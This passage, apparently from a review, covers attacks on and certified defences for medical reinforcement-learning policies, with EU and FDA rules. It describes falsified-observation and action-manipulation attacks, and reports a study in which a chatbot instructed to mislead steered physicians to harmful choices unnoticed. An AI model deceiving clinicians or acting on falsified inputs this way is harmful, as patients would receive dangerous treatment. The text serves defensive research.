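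| Penalty weight set by a tolerated loss | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

The learned-opponent method collapsed partly because Andam and colleagues trained each older method alone. The inventors of the learned-opponent method got their best results by combining it with the penalty. For another older method, WocaR-RL, adding the penalty raised the score under the strongest attack on HalfCheetah from −89 to 4,397.

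The algorithm used to train an attacker can matter as much as the number of attackers. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that one robustly trained Walker2d policy scored 3,967 against an attack trained with one RL algorithm, but 281 against the same attack trained with another.

The method in the third row of the table does not need a second learner. It calculates how likely each action in ordinary training runs would have been under the worst permitted readings. It then reweights the runs by importance sampling, the technique used to evaluate the AI Clinician, to estimate the reward under attack. Training was faster than with the older robust methods, but on Hopper the score without an attack was 27% lower than with the 2020 penalty.

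The method in the last row avoids setting the penalty's weight by trial and error. The designer sets the largest acceptable loss, such as 20% of the ordinary score. During training, the weight rises when the estimated loss exceeds this limit and falls otherwise. The actual loss can still exceed the limit, because the program uses approximations and leaves out some terms of the bound. The Hopper policy in the table had a limit of 20% and lost 43%. A stricter limit did not reliably improve the score under attack. On HalfCheetah, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% cut the score under one type of attack from 4,680 to 888.

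Researchers have paid less attention to the choice of perturbation budget. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*, added an error of 0.3 to each input of a Hopper policy, one input at a time. An error in the robot's height cut its score by 58%, while an error in its angle cut it by 2%. They propose a separate limit for each input and each state, calculated from the loss the designer would tolerate. So far they have used these limits to test finished policies, not to train them. In medicine, such limits would show which measurements a policy depends on most, but information about how inaccurate those measurements are in practice has to come from the laboratory or the device maker.

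### A prostate cancer policy with an uncertain blood marker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied when to pause abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. The drug suppresses sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones, so continuous treatment lets the resistant cells grow without competition. Pausing the drug lets the sensitive cells recover and slow the growth of the resistant ones.

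Doctors track the tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, they paused the drug when PSA fell below half its starting value and resumed it when PSA returned to the starting value. Patients' median time to progression was more than twice as long as in a comparison group on continuous treatment.

The simulator follows the numbers of sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R:

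dS/dt = r_S × S × [1 − (S + R)/(K(1 − 0.95u))]

dR/dt = r_R × R × [1 − (6S + R)/K].

Here r_S and r_R are growth rates, K is the number of cells the body can support, set at 10,000, and u is 1 with the drug and 0 without it. The drug cuts the capacity for sensitive cells from 10,000 to 500. The factor 6 means one sensitive cell limits the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells do. With 1,700 sensitive cells, 6S is above 10,000, so the resistant cells die off. Other researchers fitted this model to the PSA records of 32 patients, and Xie and colleagues created further virtual patients by varying the fitted starting numbers.

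Every 28 days, for up to 65 months, the policy chooses whether to give the drug or pause it. It receives only its own earlier decisions and the logarithm of PSA divided by its starting value, not S or R. The reward is 1 for each month until progression, defined as the tumour being 20% larger than at the start. A safety rule forces treatment at the first visit and whenever measured PSA is at or above its starting value.

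Xie and colleagues trained one policy with exact PSA values and a second with random errors. At each visit, they added an error drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 to the logarithm of the second policy's PSA value. They trained a third policy against an opponent that changes the course of the disease. The table shows the average number of months without progression for 1,000 virtual patients and, where the paper reports it, the share of patients harmed. Patients count as harmed if their disease progressed more than three months earlier than it would have on continuous treatment.

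| Treatment | Exact PSA | Random PSA errors | Altered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous drug | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Rule from the pilot trial | 29.6; 28.4% | 16.5; 43.8% | 17.9; 45.9% |
| Policy trained with exact PSA | 50.4; 0.2% | 33.0; 14.4% | 39.1; 12.2% |
| Policy trained with PSA errors | 45.9; 0.1% | 44.5; 2.0% | 40.9 |
| Policy trained against altered disease | 48.8; 0.0% | 38.7 | 46.6; 1.3% |

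PSA errors reduced the ordinary policy's result by 17.4 months. Training with such errors recovered 11.5 of those months and cut the share of harmed patients from 14.4% to 2.0%, but the resulting policy did 4.4 months worse when PSA was exact. Even with errors, the ordinary policy did better than the trial's rule did without them. PSA errors did not affect continuous treatment because, like the policy that never gives insulin, it does not use the reading.

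### How an error of 0.2 hides a growing tumour

On the logarithmic scale, an error of −0.2 multiplies the PSA value by e^−0.2, or 0.82, and an error of +0.2 multiplies it by 1.22. For a tumour at 120% of its starting size, the logarithm is 0.182. With an error of −0.2, the policy receives −0.018, or 98% of the starting value. The disease has progressed, but the safety rule does not force treatment because the measured PSA is below its starting value.

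An error this large, between −0.2 and −0.182, occurs at 4.4% of visits. Smaller growth is hidden more often. A tumour at 110% of its starting size appears to be below that size at 26% of visits, and the treatment break may then continue for another month.

In this model, a tumour that has only sensitive cells and started at half the body's capacity grows from 91% to 120% of its starting size in 28 days without the drug. The drug therefore has to resume while the tumour is still smaller than at the start. Under the trial's rule, the drug resumes only once PSA has returned to its starting value, which probably explains much of the harm the rule causes even with exact readings.

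A policy given exact PSA readings can wait to resume treatment until the tumour is just below 91%. With random errors, a tumour at 95% gives a reading below 91% at 40% of visits, and another month without the drug at that size would lead to progression. A policy trained with these errors can learn to resume treatment earlier. Earlier treatment leaves fewer sensitive cells to hold back the resistant ones, which is probably one reason this policy loses 4.4 months when PSA is exact.

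Xie and colleagues chose the size of the errors to match a published figure of about 19%, the smallest change between two PSA tests that doctors can distinguish from ordinary variation. But that figure includes the errors of both tests. Under the usual 95% formula, it implies a standard deviation of about 7% for a single test, compared with about 12% for the simulated errors. Ordinary laboratory and biological variation might therefore do less damage than the table suggests. On the other hand, even an accurate PSA test is an imperfect measure of the tumour, since a cancer can progress on scans without any rise in PSA.

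### Random errors are not an attack

The false PSA values in this experiment were random, not chosen by an attacker. Each error was independent of the tumour's size and of earlier errors, so high and low readings tended to cancel out over several months. A policy with memory can average out such errors, but not one that always points in the same direction, such as the lasting bias in the glucose sensor example.

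An attacker with the same budget could subtract 0.2 at every visit. The trial's rule would then resume treatment only when the tumour had reached 122% of its starting size, by which point the disease would already have progressed. The rule would fail the first time the tumour grew back during a treatment break. The learned policies might do better, because they can resume treatment before the safety rule forces them to, but Xie and colleagues did not test them against readings chosen by an attacker.

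The opponent in Xie and colleagues' study acts on the disease instead. They drew 32 pairs of values for the strength of competition between the two cell types and the cells' growth rates. Each month, the tumour follows one of these 32 versions of the model. The opponent picks the version with probability ρ, and otherwise the program picks one at random. During training, they updated the opponent four times for each update of the policy. They then trained a new opponent against each finished policy to measure the policy's robustness.

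The "altered disease" column in the table is for ρ = 0.25, where the opponent controls a quarter of the months on average. Training against it raised the average from 39.1 to 46.6 months and lowered it by only 1.6 months in the unaltered model. When the opponent controlled every month, policies trained this way lasted 23 to 25 months, compared with 17.5 for the ordinary policy. On 32 new versions of the disease, their advantage was smaller, at 19 to 20 months compared with 17.4, but they harmed only 0.1% of patients, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary policy.

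Training against altered disease partly protected the policy against PSA errors. Although its training included no false readings, the policy lasted 38.7 months with random PSA errors, a gain about half as large as that from training with the errors themselves. Training with PSA errors helped less when the opponent altered the disease, adding only 1.8 months. Xie and colleagues recommend training against altered disease by default and adding PSA errors where measurement is a concern, but they report no policy trained on both.

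The missing experiment would need few changes to their program. The opponent would choose the PSA error at each visit, within the same limit of 0.2, while the disease followed its usual course. This would be a state-adversarial MDP as Zhang and colleagues define it, and it would show how much of the 44.5 months remains when the opponent chooses the errors.

### What robust training costs

The policy trained with PSA errors gains an average of 11.5 months if the errors occur and loses 4.4 if they do not. Judged only on average months, it is the better choice if errors of this size are more than about 28% likely. A designer who also wants to avoid harming patients would accept it at a lower probability, because it harms slightly fewer patients even when PSA measurements are exact.

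A penalty on changes in behaviour also discourages the policy from responding to genuine changes within the budget, as in the septic shock example. An opponent that learns is more selective, since it falsifies the readings that lead to the greatest loss. But if its budget is too large, it too can make a policy ignore useful information, as in the insulin example.

In practice, the budget is partly a guess. Xie and colleagues used PSA errors of only one size, in both training and testing, so 44.5 months is close to a best case for that method. When they altered the disease instead and let the amount of interference differ between training and testing, the policies that did best in a test were those trained with a similar amount.

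Training against false readings would give a policy no particular protection against an attacker who changes its actions instead. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who replaces the learner's actions during training. The learner sees accurate observations, but each result comes from an action it did not choose, and it gradually adopts the policy the attacker wants. The attacker only has to watch the states, actions and rewards.

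The lack of a simulator is the greatest obstacle for many medical policies. Training a policy in turns with an opponent requires knowing how a patient would respond to the doses that false readings would lead to, and stored sepsis records do not contain this information. The 2020 penalty is easier to use with such records because it only compares the policy's actions on a true and a false reading of the same patient. Researchers could use it to train a sepsis policy, but they would still have no direct way to measure how much harm it prevents.

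Results from a simulator are only as good as its assumptions. Xie and colleagues also trained policies on a broad range of invented patients and tested them on the 32 fitted ones. When PSA measurements contained errors, the policy trained with errors lasted 42.1 months and the ordinary policy lasted 26.9, so the benefit does not depend on training on similar patients. But the invented and fitted patients follow the same equations, which assume that all cancer cells produce equal amounts of PSA.

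The definition of progression matters even more. Xie and colleagues count growth during a treatment break as progression, while another research group counts only growth under treatment. With the second definition and exact PSA, the trial's rule lasted 52.6 months, and the learned policy lasted 53.8, as did a rule that gave the drug only when the safety rule required it.

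## What can be proved about a policy, and what regulators require

Testing a policy with attacks can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out, as the robot policies that failed against stronger opponents showed. Certification, a mathematical guarantee, covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers prove three different things about policies:

- For one patient's record, no perturbation within the budget changes the decision.
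- Over a whole course of treatment, no attacker within the budget can push the expected reward below a stated bound.
- In a given model of a disease, the policy leads to a stated event, such as survival, with an exactly calculated probability.

Researchers have calculated exact probabilities for a sepsis policy. Guarantees against attack appear to have stayed with images, games and simple control tasks.

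### Proving that one decision cannot change

Bound propagation follows a range of inputs through a model instead of a single input. In the earlier example of a linear drug score, the patient scored 0.7 and the system gave the drug when the score was above 0.9. If an attacker can change each of the three features by up to 0.03, the score can move by at most 0.03 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.18. The score can't exceed 0.88, so no such attack can make the system give the drug. If each feature can change by up to 0.05, the score can reach 1.0 and the guarantee no longer holds.

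For a neural network, a program calculates such a range for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges are usually too wide because the program treats the units as if they could all reach their extremes at once. The program may therefore fail to certify a safe decision, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

CARRL, an early RL method, uses these ranges to choose actions. It calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have if the true state lies within ε of the observation, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*).

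Bound propagation becomes difficult for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact guarantee for a method that places no limit on a network's size. Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
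2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the output with the most votes.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate a radius R. No change to the input shorter than R, measured in the L2 norm, can alter the winning output.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With only two possible outputs, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Noise of 0.25 and a 90% vote therefore give a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

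The guarantee holds because an attack that moves the input moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new distributions of copies overlap. In the worst case, a move of length d reduces the 90% vote to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. After a move of 0.25, the vote is still at least 61%. At 0.32, it can fall to 50%, and the output may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

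In practice, the program must estimate the vote from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 87%, which lowers the radius to 0.28. Even if all 1,000 agreed, the radius would be only about 0.62.

Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right under any attack within that radius on 49%. For a radius of 3, the best classifier's figures were 44% and 12%.

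### What a radius of 0.32 covers in a questionnaire

Liu's scale runs from −1 to 1, so with ages from 18 to 85, one unit is 33.5 years. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers an age error of about 10.7 years if nothing else changes. If all 50 columns change equally, each can move by only 0.32/√50, or about 0.045, which is about 1.5 years of age. The table compares several changes with the radius.

| Change to the record | Size in the L2 norm | Within 0.32? |
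|---|---|---|
| Age wrong by 10 years | 0.30 | Yes |
| Seven columns each wrong by 0.1 | 0.26 | Yes |
| All 50 columns each wrong by 0.1 | 0.71 | No |
| One yes/no answer reversed | 2 | No |

The final classifier receives about seven columns from a typical interview. A certificate of this size would therefore rule out attacks at Liu's smallest budget, 0.1 per column, on a patient whose vote reached 90%. The drawback is that noise of 0.25 shifts the recorded age by about eight years in a typical noisy copy.

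The certificate would not cover the most realistic attack, in which a patient lies about a single yes/no question. Covering that lie requires a radius of 2. With noise of 0.25, the vote would have to be almost unanimous, and a program would need about 11 quadrillion copies, all in agreement, to establish that it was. Raising the noise to 1 lowers the required vote to 97.7%, but that much noise pushes 16% of yes/no answers past the midpoint, so the classifier has to work with many apparently wrong answers.

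### Guarantees for yes/no answers

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that smoothing can use other kinds of noise. For yes/no answers, the natural choice is to reverse some at random.

Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being reversed in each copy, and "high risk" wins 90% of the votes. If the patient answers a question honestly, 80% of the copies contain that answer and 20% contain the opposite. In the worst case, "high risk" gets the votes of all the copies with the honest answer and half of the rest. If the patient lies about that question, the two groups swap sizes. "High risk" then gets 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%, and still wins. One lie about any question therefore cannot change the prediction. By the same reasoning, "high risk" needs more than 96.9% of the votes to withstand two lies.

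For a short questionnaire, a prediction can be proved robust without adding noise. The earlier test uses 37 simulated interviews to try every way to tell up to two lies in eight yes/no answers. If the prediction is the same every time, this proves that up to two lies cannot change it for that person. Even with 50 separate yes/no answers, there are only 1,276 versions to try. For age and other numerical answers, the program could combine this search with bound propagation.

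Sometimes a designer knows how often people give false answers but not which people do. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses a problem of this kind. A POMDP is an MDP in which the policy receives only an observation, and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. The method looks for the largest error in those probabilities that lowers a policy's expected reward by no more than a chosen amount. For example, if a policy was designed for a population in which 5% of smokers deny smoking, the calculation might show that it remains acceptable when up to 15% do.

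### From one decision to a whole treatment

A guarantee for each decision extends to the whole treatment only if it holds at every step, in which case every action and the total reward stay the same. If it fails once, the policy may give a different dose and the patient may enter a state that nobody checked. The certificates for the remaining steps would then no longer apply, because they cover the states the patient would otherwise have reached.

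Confidence that every certificate is correct also falls with the number of decisions. If the certificates for an insulin controller's 288 daily decisions each have an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 75%.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) pointed out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can watch how the policy reacts to the noise at one step and use this to choose the next perturbation. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not allow for that, because it assumes that the attack only shifts the distribution of noisy copies.

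Kumar and colleagues solved this by certifying the total reward directly. The smoothed policy adds fresh noise to every observation before it acts, and a program runs it through many complete episodes. Suppose it succeeds with probability p when nobody interferes. Against any attacker whose perturbations over the whole episode have a combined L2 size of at most B, it still succeeds with probability of at least

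Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof shows that, for this bound, no attacker is stronger than one who spends the entire budget on a single feature of the first observation. Individual actions may change under attack, as long as the final result stays good enough. For rewards on a continuous scale, the program applies the same formula to the probability of reaching each reward level and combines the results.

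In an invented insulin example, glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL are scaled to run from −1 to 1, so one unit is 180 mg/dL, and σ is 0.25. If the smoothed policy avoids hypoglycaemia on 95% of simulated days, the bound guarantees that it still does so on at least 74% of them against an attacker with a budget of 0.25 for the day. That budget lets the attacker shift one reading by 45 mg/dL, or all 288 of the day's readings by only 2.7 mg/dL each.

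A sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too high all day would use a budget of 4.7, and the guaranteed success rate would be almost zero. The bound is therefore weakest against the lasting errors that are hardest for a controller to correct. The noise is also a problem because it typically shifts each glucose reading by 45 mg/dL.

Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for short episodes in tests on two simple control tasks and two Atari games. For one round of Pong and for Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under attack. The guarantees did not scale to the length of a full game of Pong.

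*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and total rewards. For a single action, the method averages each Q-value over noisy copies of the state, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and puts the two highest values into Cohen and colleagues' formula in place of the vote shares. If the best dose has a value of 0.80 and the next best 0.70, noise of 0.25 gives a radius of only 0.04. Doses with similar long-term results are therefore hard to certify, although confusing them may do little harm.

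One method finds a lower bound on total reward by searching a tree. In each state, it identifies the actions an attacker could cause within the budget, follows every resulting sequence of events and takes the lowest total. This works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, but patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment.

Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on two Atari games, a driving task and Cartpole. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 produced some of the highest guarantees. Policies with the same score under attack sometimes had very different guaranteed scores.

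### Newer certificates for total reward

Later work has improved the bounds without removing their main limits. Policy smoothing calculates its bound from the probability of reaching each level of reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead searches directly for the lowest possible average reward. According to Li and colleagues' review, this method also covers budgets in the L1 norm and the L0 norm, which counts how many features change. An L0 budget suits a questionnaire because it limits how many answers may be false.

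Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) observed in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that guaranteed rewards fall quickly to zero as the budget grows. Earlier researchers had prepared policies for smoothing simply by adding noise during training. Wang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favors a larger certified radius at each step. Because this term can distort the Q-values, they trained a second network in the ordinary way and had the first imitate its choices. Their guaranteed rewards were up to twice those of earlier methods.

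Li and colleagues extended these guarantees in September 2026 to designers who want to avoid bad outcomes as well as achieve a good average. For a total reward X, they certify

(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], with β below 0,

which is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose one treatment always gives 10 months without progression, while another gives 0 or 20 months with equal chances. Both average 10 months, but with β = −0.05 the uncertain treatment counts as only 7.6.

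Policies that Li and colleagues trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than ordinary ones, especially for larger attack budgets, but too much caution lowered the guarantees again. The experiments covered a simulated moon landing, Cartpole and a machine-replacement problem. The derivation of these guarantees assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, which would be a strong assumption for a patient whose readings arrive all day.

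All these methods for bounding total reward need a simulator, because they run the smoothed policy through thousands of episodes. They can't be used for a sepsis policy when only stored records are available.

### Exact survival probabilities in a sepsis model

Without a simulator, researchers can build an MDP from stored records and calculate its outcomes exactly. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built such a model in *ICU-Sepsis* from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III, largely following the method behind the AI Clinician. It has 716 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a dose 40 times in one state, and the patient then moved to a particular second state 10 times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25.

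*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, February 2026) analyses this MDP by model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from the transition probabilities instead of estimating it from sample runs. In a small example from the paper, treatment A leads from the starting state to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients in the second state survive with probability 0.8. The probability of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 under treatment A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under treatment B. These are the highest and lowest survival probabilities possible under any policy in this example.

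The table gives the results for the full sepsis model. The figure for random doses comes from Choudhary and colleagues.

| Policy | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 63.3% |
| Doses chosen at random | 78% |
| Gross's trained policy | 87.5% |
| Best possible | 87.5% |

The trained policy reached the best possible result, but Gross had first trained it to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had already found. During the RL training that followed, a shield replaced any suboptimal dose with an optimal one. Verification therefore confirmed only that the network had learned the solution it was given.

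The worst-case survival figure of 63.3% also holds under attack. Someone who falsifies observations can only make the policy choose different doses from the same 25, so survival in this model cannot fall below that figure, however much the observations are changed. To find the worst case for an attacker who can make only smaller changes, one could list the doses the policy might then choose in each state and use the model checker to find the worst combination. COOL-MC, the program Gross used, can test policies with altered observations, but Gross did not run that test here.

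The analysis also showed that the policy relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. This was the most important of 47 features in 93.4% of states, and removing it lowered survival more than removing any other. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, it would be vulnerable to an error in a single field of the record.

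The network's dependence on the previous fluid dose may have a less worrying explanation. Each state always has the same 47 values, so the network only had to tell 716 fixed points apart, and the previous dose may have been a convenient way to do that. Either way, the survival figure of 87.5% did not reveal the dependence.

### Why a proof about the model is not a proof about patients

The calculation is exact, but its input probabilities are estimates. Choudhary and colleagues used a dose's own results only if doctors had given it more than 20 times in that state. If 18 of 21 patients improved after a dose, the model uses a probability of 86%, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 97%. The best policy probably looks better than it is, because the calculation tends to select doses whose recorded patients happened to do well.

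The model assigns rarer doses the average result of the common ones, so a dose that doctors avoided because it would kill the patient appears no more dangerous than their usual treatment. This makes the guarantee against attack especially unreliable, since a false blood-pressure reading might lead to such a dose. The 63.3% is the worst result from treatments doctors often gave, and a patient given a rarer one could do worse.

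The model also treats all patients in a state as identical and cannot separate the effect of a dose from the reasons doctors had for giving it. Its records date from 2001 to 2012. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

### A proved dose limit and a missing test

A second medical proof concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic records to choose a dose every 12 hours. The network learned from examples, not by RL.

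The proof has two parts. One program checks the network on its own, to verify that for every permitted concentration, the chosen dose does not raise the peak above the safe limit. A second program proves that, in a model of the body, this condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses. The guarantee therefore does not weaken as treatment gets longer, unlike the bounds for smoothed policies.

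The proof assumes that the measured concentration is correct. Suppose the safe limit is 20 units, the true concentration is 15 and a false reading shows 10. The network may then give a dose that adds 10 units, bringing the true concentration to 25. If the error can never exceed 5 units, requiring every dose to leave a margin of 5 units below the limit would restore the guarantee, but the patient would receive less of the drug. The proved condition also sets no minimum, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it.

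The model of the body is also simple. It describes a swallowed dose that the body gradually absorbs, whereas hospitals treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin.

Nobody appears to have tested a certified defence on a medical RL policy under attack. Xie and colleagues measured how well their prostate cancer policies withstood errors and changes in the disease, but did not prove a bound. Their simulator would be a good place to start, because policy smoothing could be added to it directly. A guarantee against one PSA error of 0.2 might be practical, but an equally strong guarantee against the same error at all 65 monthly visits would need noise about eight times (√65) as large.

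### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. They must cope with errors and faults and resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs. Developers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against specific threats, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

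Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a test with adversarial inputs, a perturbation budget or a certificate. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. A developer who considers adversarial examples a relevant threat would find it hard to show that the defences work without testing them on such examples. It is less clear how the rule on third parties applies to a patient who lies about smoking, since the system is supposed to accept the patient's answers.

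These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law now in force, has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Annex III includes pricing life and health insurance, so the earlier date would apply to an insurer that used a questionnaire like Liu's to set prices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, except systems for public authorities, which have until August 2030.

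Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the only exceptions may be a narrow group of low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Industry groups wanted the medical-device regulations alone to govern AI in devices, but the final compromise kept both those regulations and the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would leave the AI Act with only a limited role for medical devices.

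Technical standards will probably determine what developers test. Orrick notes that difficulties with these standards helped cause the delay, and that the Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and the existing product laws together.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, is the main US cybersecurity rule for medical devices. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix weaknesses after sale, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The section does not mention adversarial examples.

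The June 2025 version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration tests and tests with malformed or unexpected inputs. These tests may miss attacks on medical reinforcement-learning systems. For example, a glucose reading changed from 60 to 160 mg/dL is still a valid number in the correct format, so the software has no technical reason to reject it. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices addresses such attacks more directly, listing inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats. Both documents contain recommendations, not binding requirements.

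Section 515C of the same Act lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to a device after approval, such as retraining a model on new data, and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the FDA asks for test methods and acceptance criteria but does not specifically require tests with adversarial inputs.

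A certificate applies only to the exact network checked, so it does not cover a retrained one. After an update, a dose that was provably stable may no longer be, even if average accuracy has improved. A manufacturer's plan could include repeating the attack tests and certification for each new version, with a minimum result that the version has to meet.

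## How clinicians respond to wrong or manipulated advice

A sepsis policy or a diagnostic chatbot, unlike an insulin controller, only advises a clinician, and developers and regulators rely on the clinician to reject bad advice. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight but does not examine how AI changes its overseers' decisions. In experiments, doctors stopped most grossly unsafe drug doses, but they made the harmful choice about half the time when a chatbot had been instructed to mislead them.

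### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief that a system gives good advice, and reliance is following that advice. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

Doctors' attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how closely they follow its advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors how they felt about AI, then compared their prescriptions with an AI's suggestions. Differences in attitude explained less than 1% of the variation in how far the doctors' doses were from the suggested ones. Surveying doctors' trust in AI is therefore unlikely to identify those who would follow a false recommendation.

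An invented example shows why it doesn't work to always follow the system's advice or always reject it. Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right decision in 75% of cases, whether or not the system is right. The table shows how many of 100 patients get the right decision.

| Doctor's behaviour | System right in 90 cases | Attacked system right in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 90 | 50 |
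| Never follows it | 75 | 75 |
| Follows only good advice | 97.5 | 87.5 |

During the attack, a doctor who always follows the advice does worse than one without the system. This failure is often due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite failure occurs when the doctor abandons the system and doesn't return to it after it is repaired, in which case 15 in every 100 patients miss a right decision that the system would have given them.

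Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have been wrong without it. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In 120 of the assisted readings, the AI's diagnosis was wrong, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 (78%). But in 81 of those 93, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, so only 12 went from right to wrong. Still, at most 39 of the 120 had been right without AI, so the wrong advice overturned at least 31% of the correct diagnoses.

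### A chatbot with instructions to mislead

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested manipulated advice on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians came from eight disciplines but shared expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases, with a conversational model to help them.

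Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing about either. One set directed the model to steer the physician towards options that expert consensus had classed as correct, and the other towards options classed as harmful.

| | Helpful instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

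After statistical adjustment, the hostile instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

Some physicians seem to have resisted better than others. The experiment covered 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician, presumably split about evenly between the two sets of instructions. If every physician had the same 49% chance of making a harmful choice each time, only about six of the 225 would have avoided harmful choices entirely, but 35 did. Differences between cases may explain part of this gap.

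The results do not apply directly to the attacks on RL policies. The model had instructions to persuade and could respond to a physician's doubts, whereas a dosing policy only displays a number. The experiment did not perturb the model's inputs, so it is closest to the altered instructions that Yang and colleagues tested, although prompt injection might have a similar effect. It also compared hostile advice with helpful advice rather than with no advice, so part of the fall from 83% to 25% reflects the loss of good help.

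Wrong advice can mislead experts even without a conversation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI's rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

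In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

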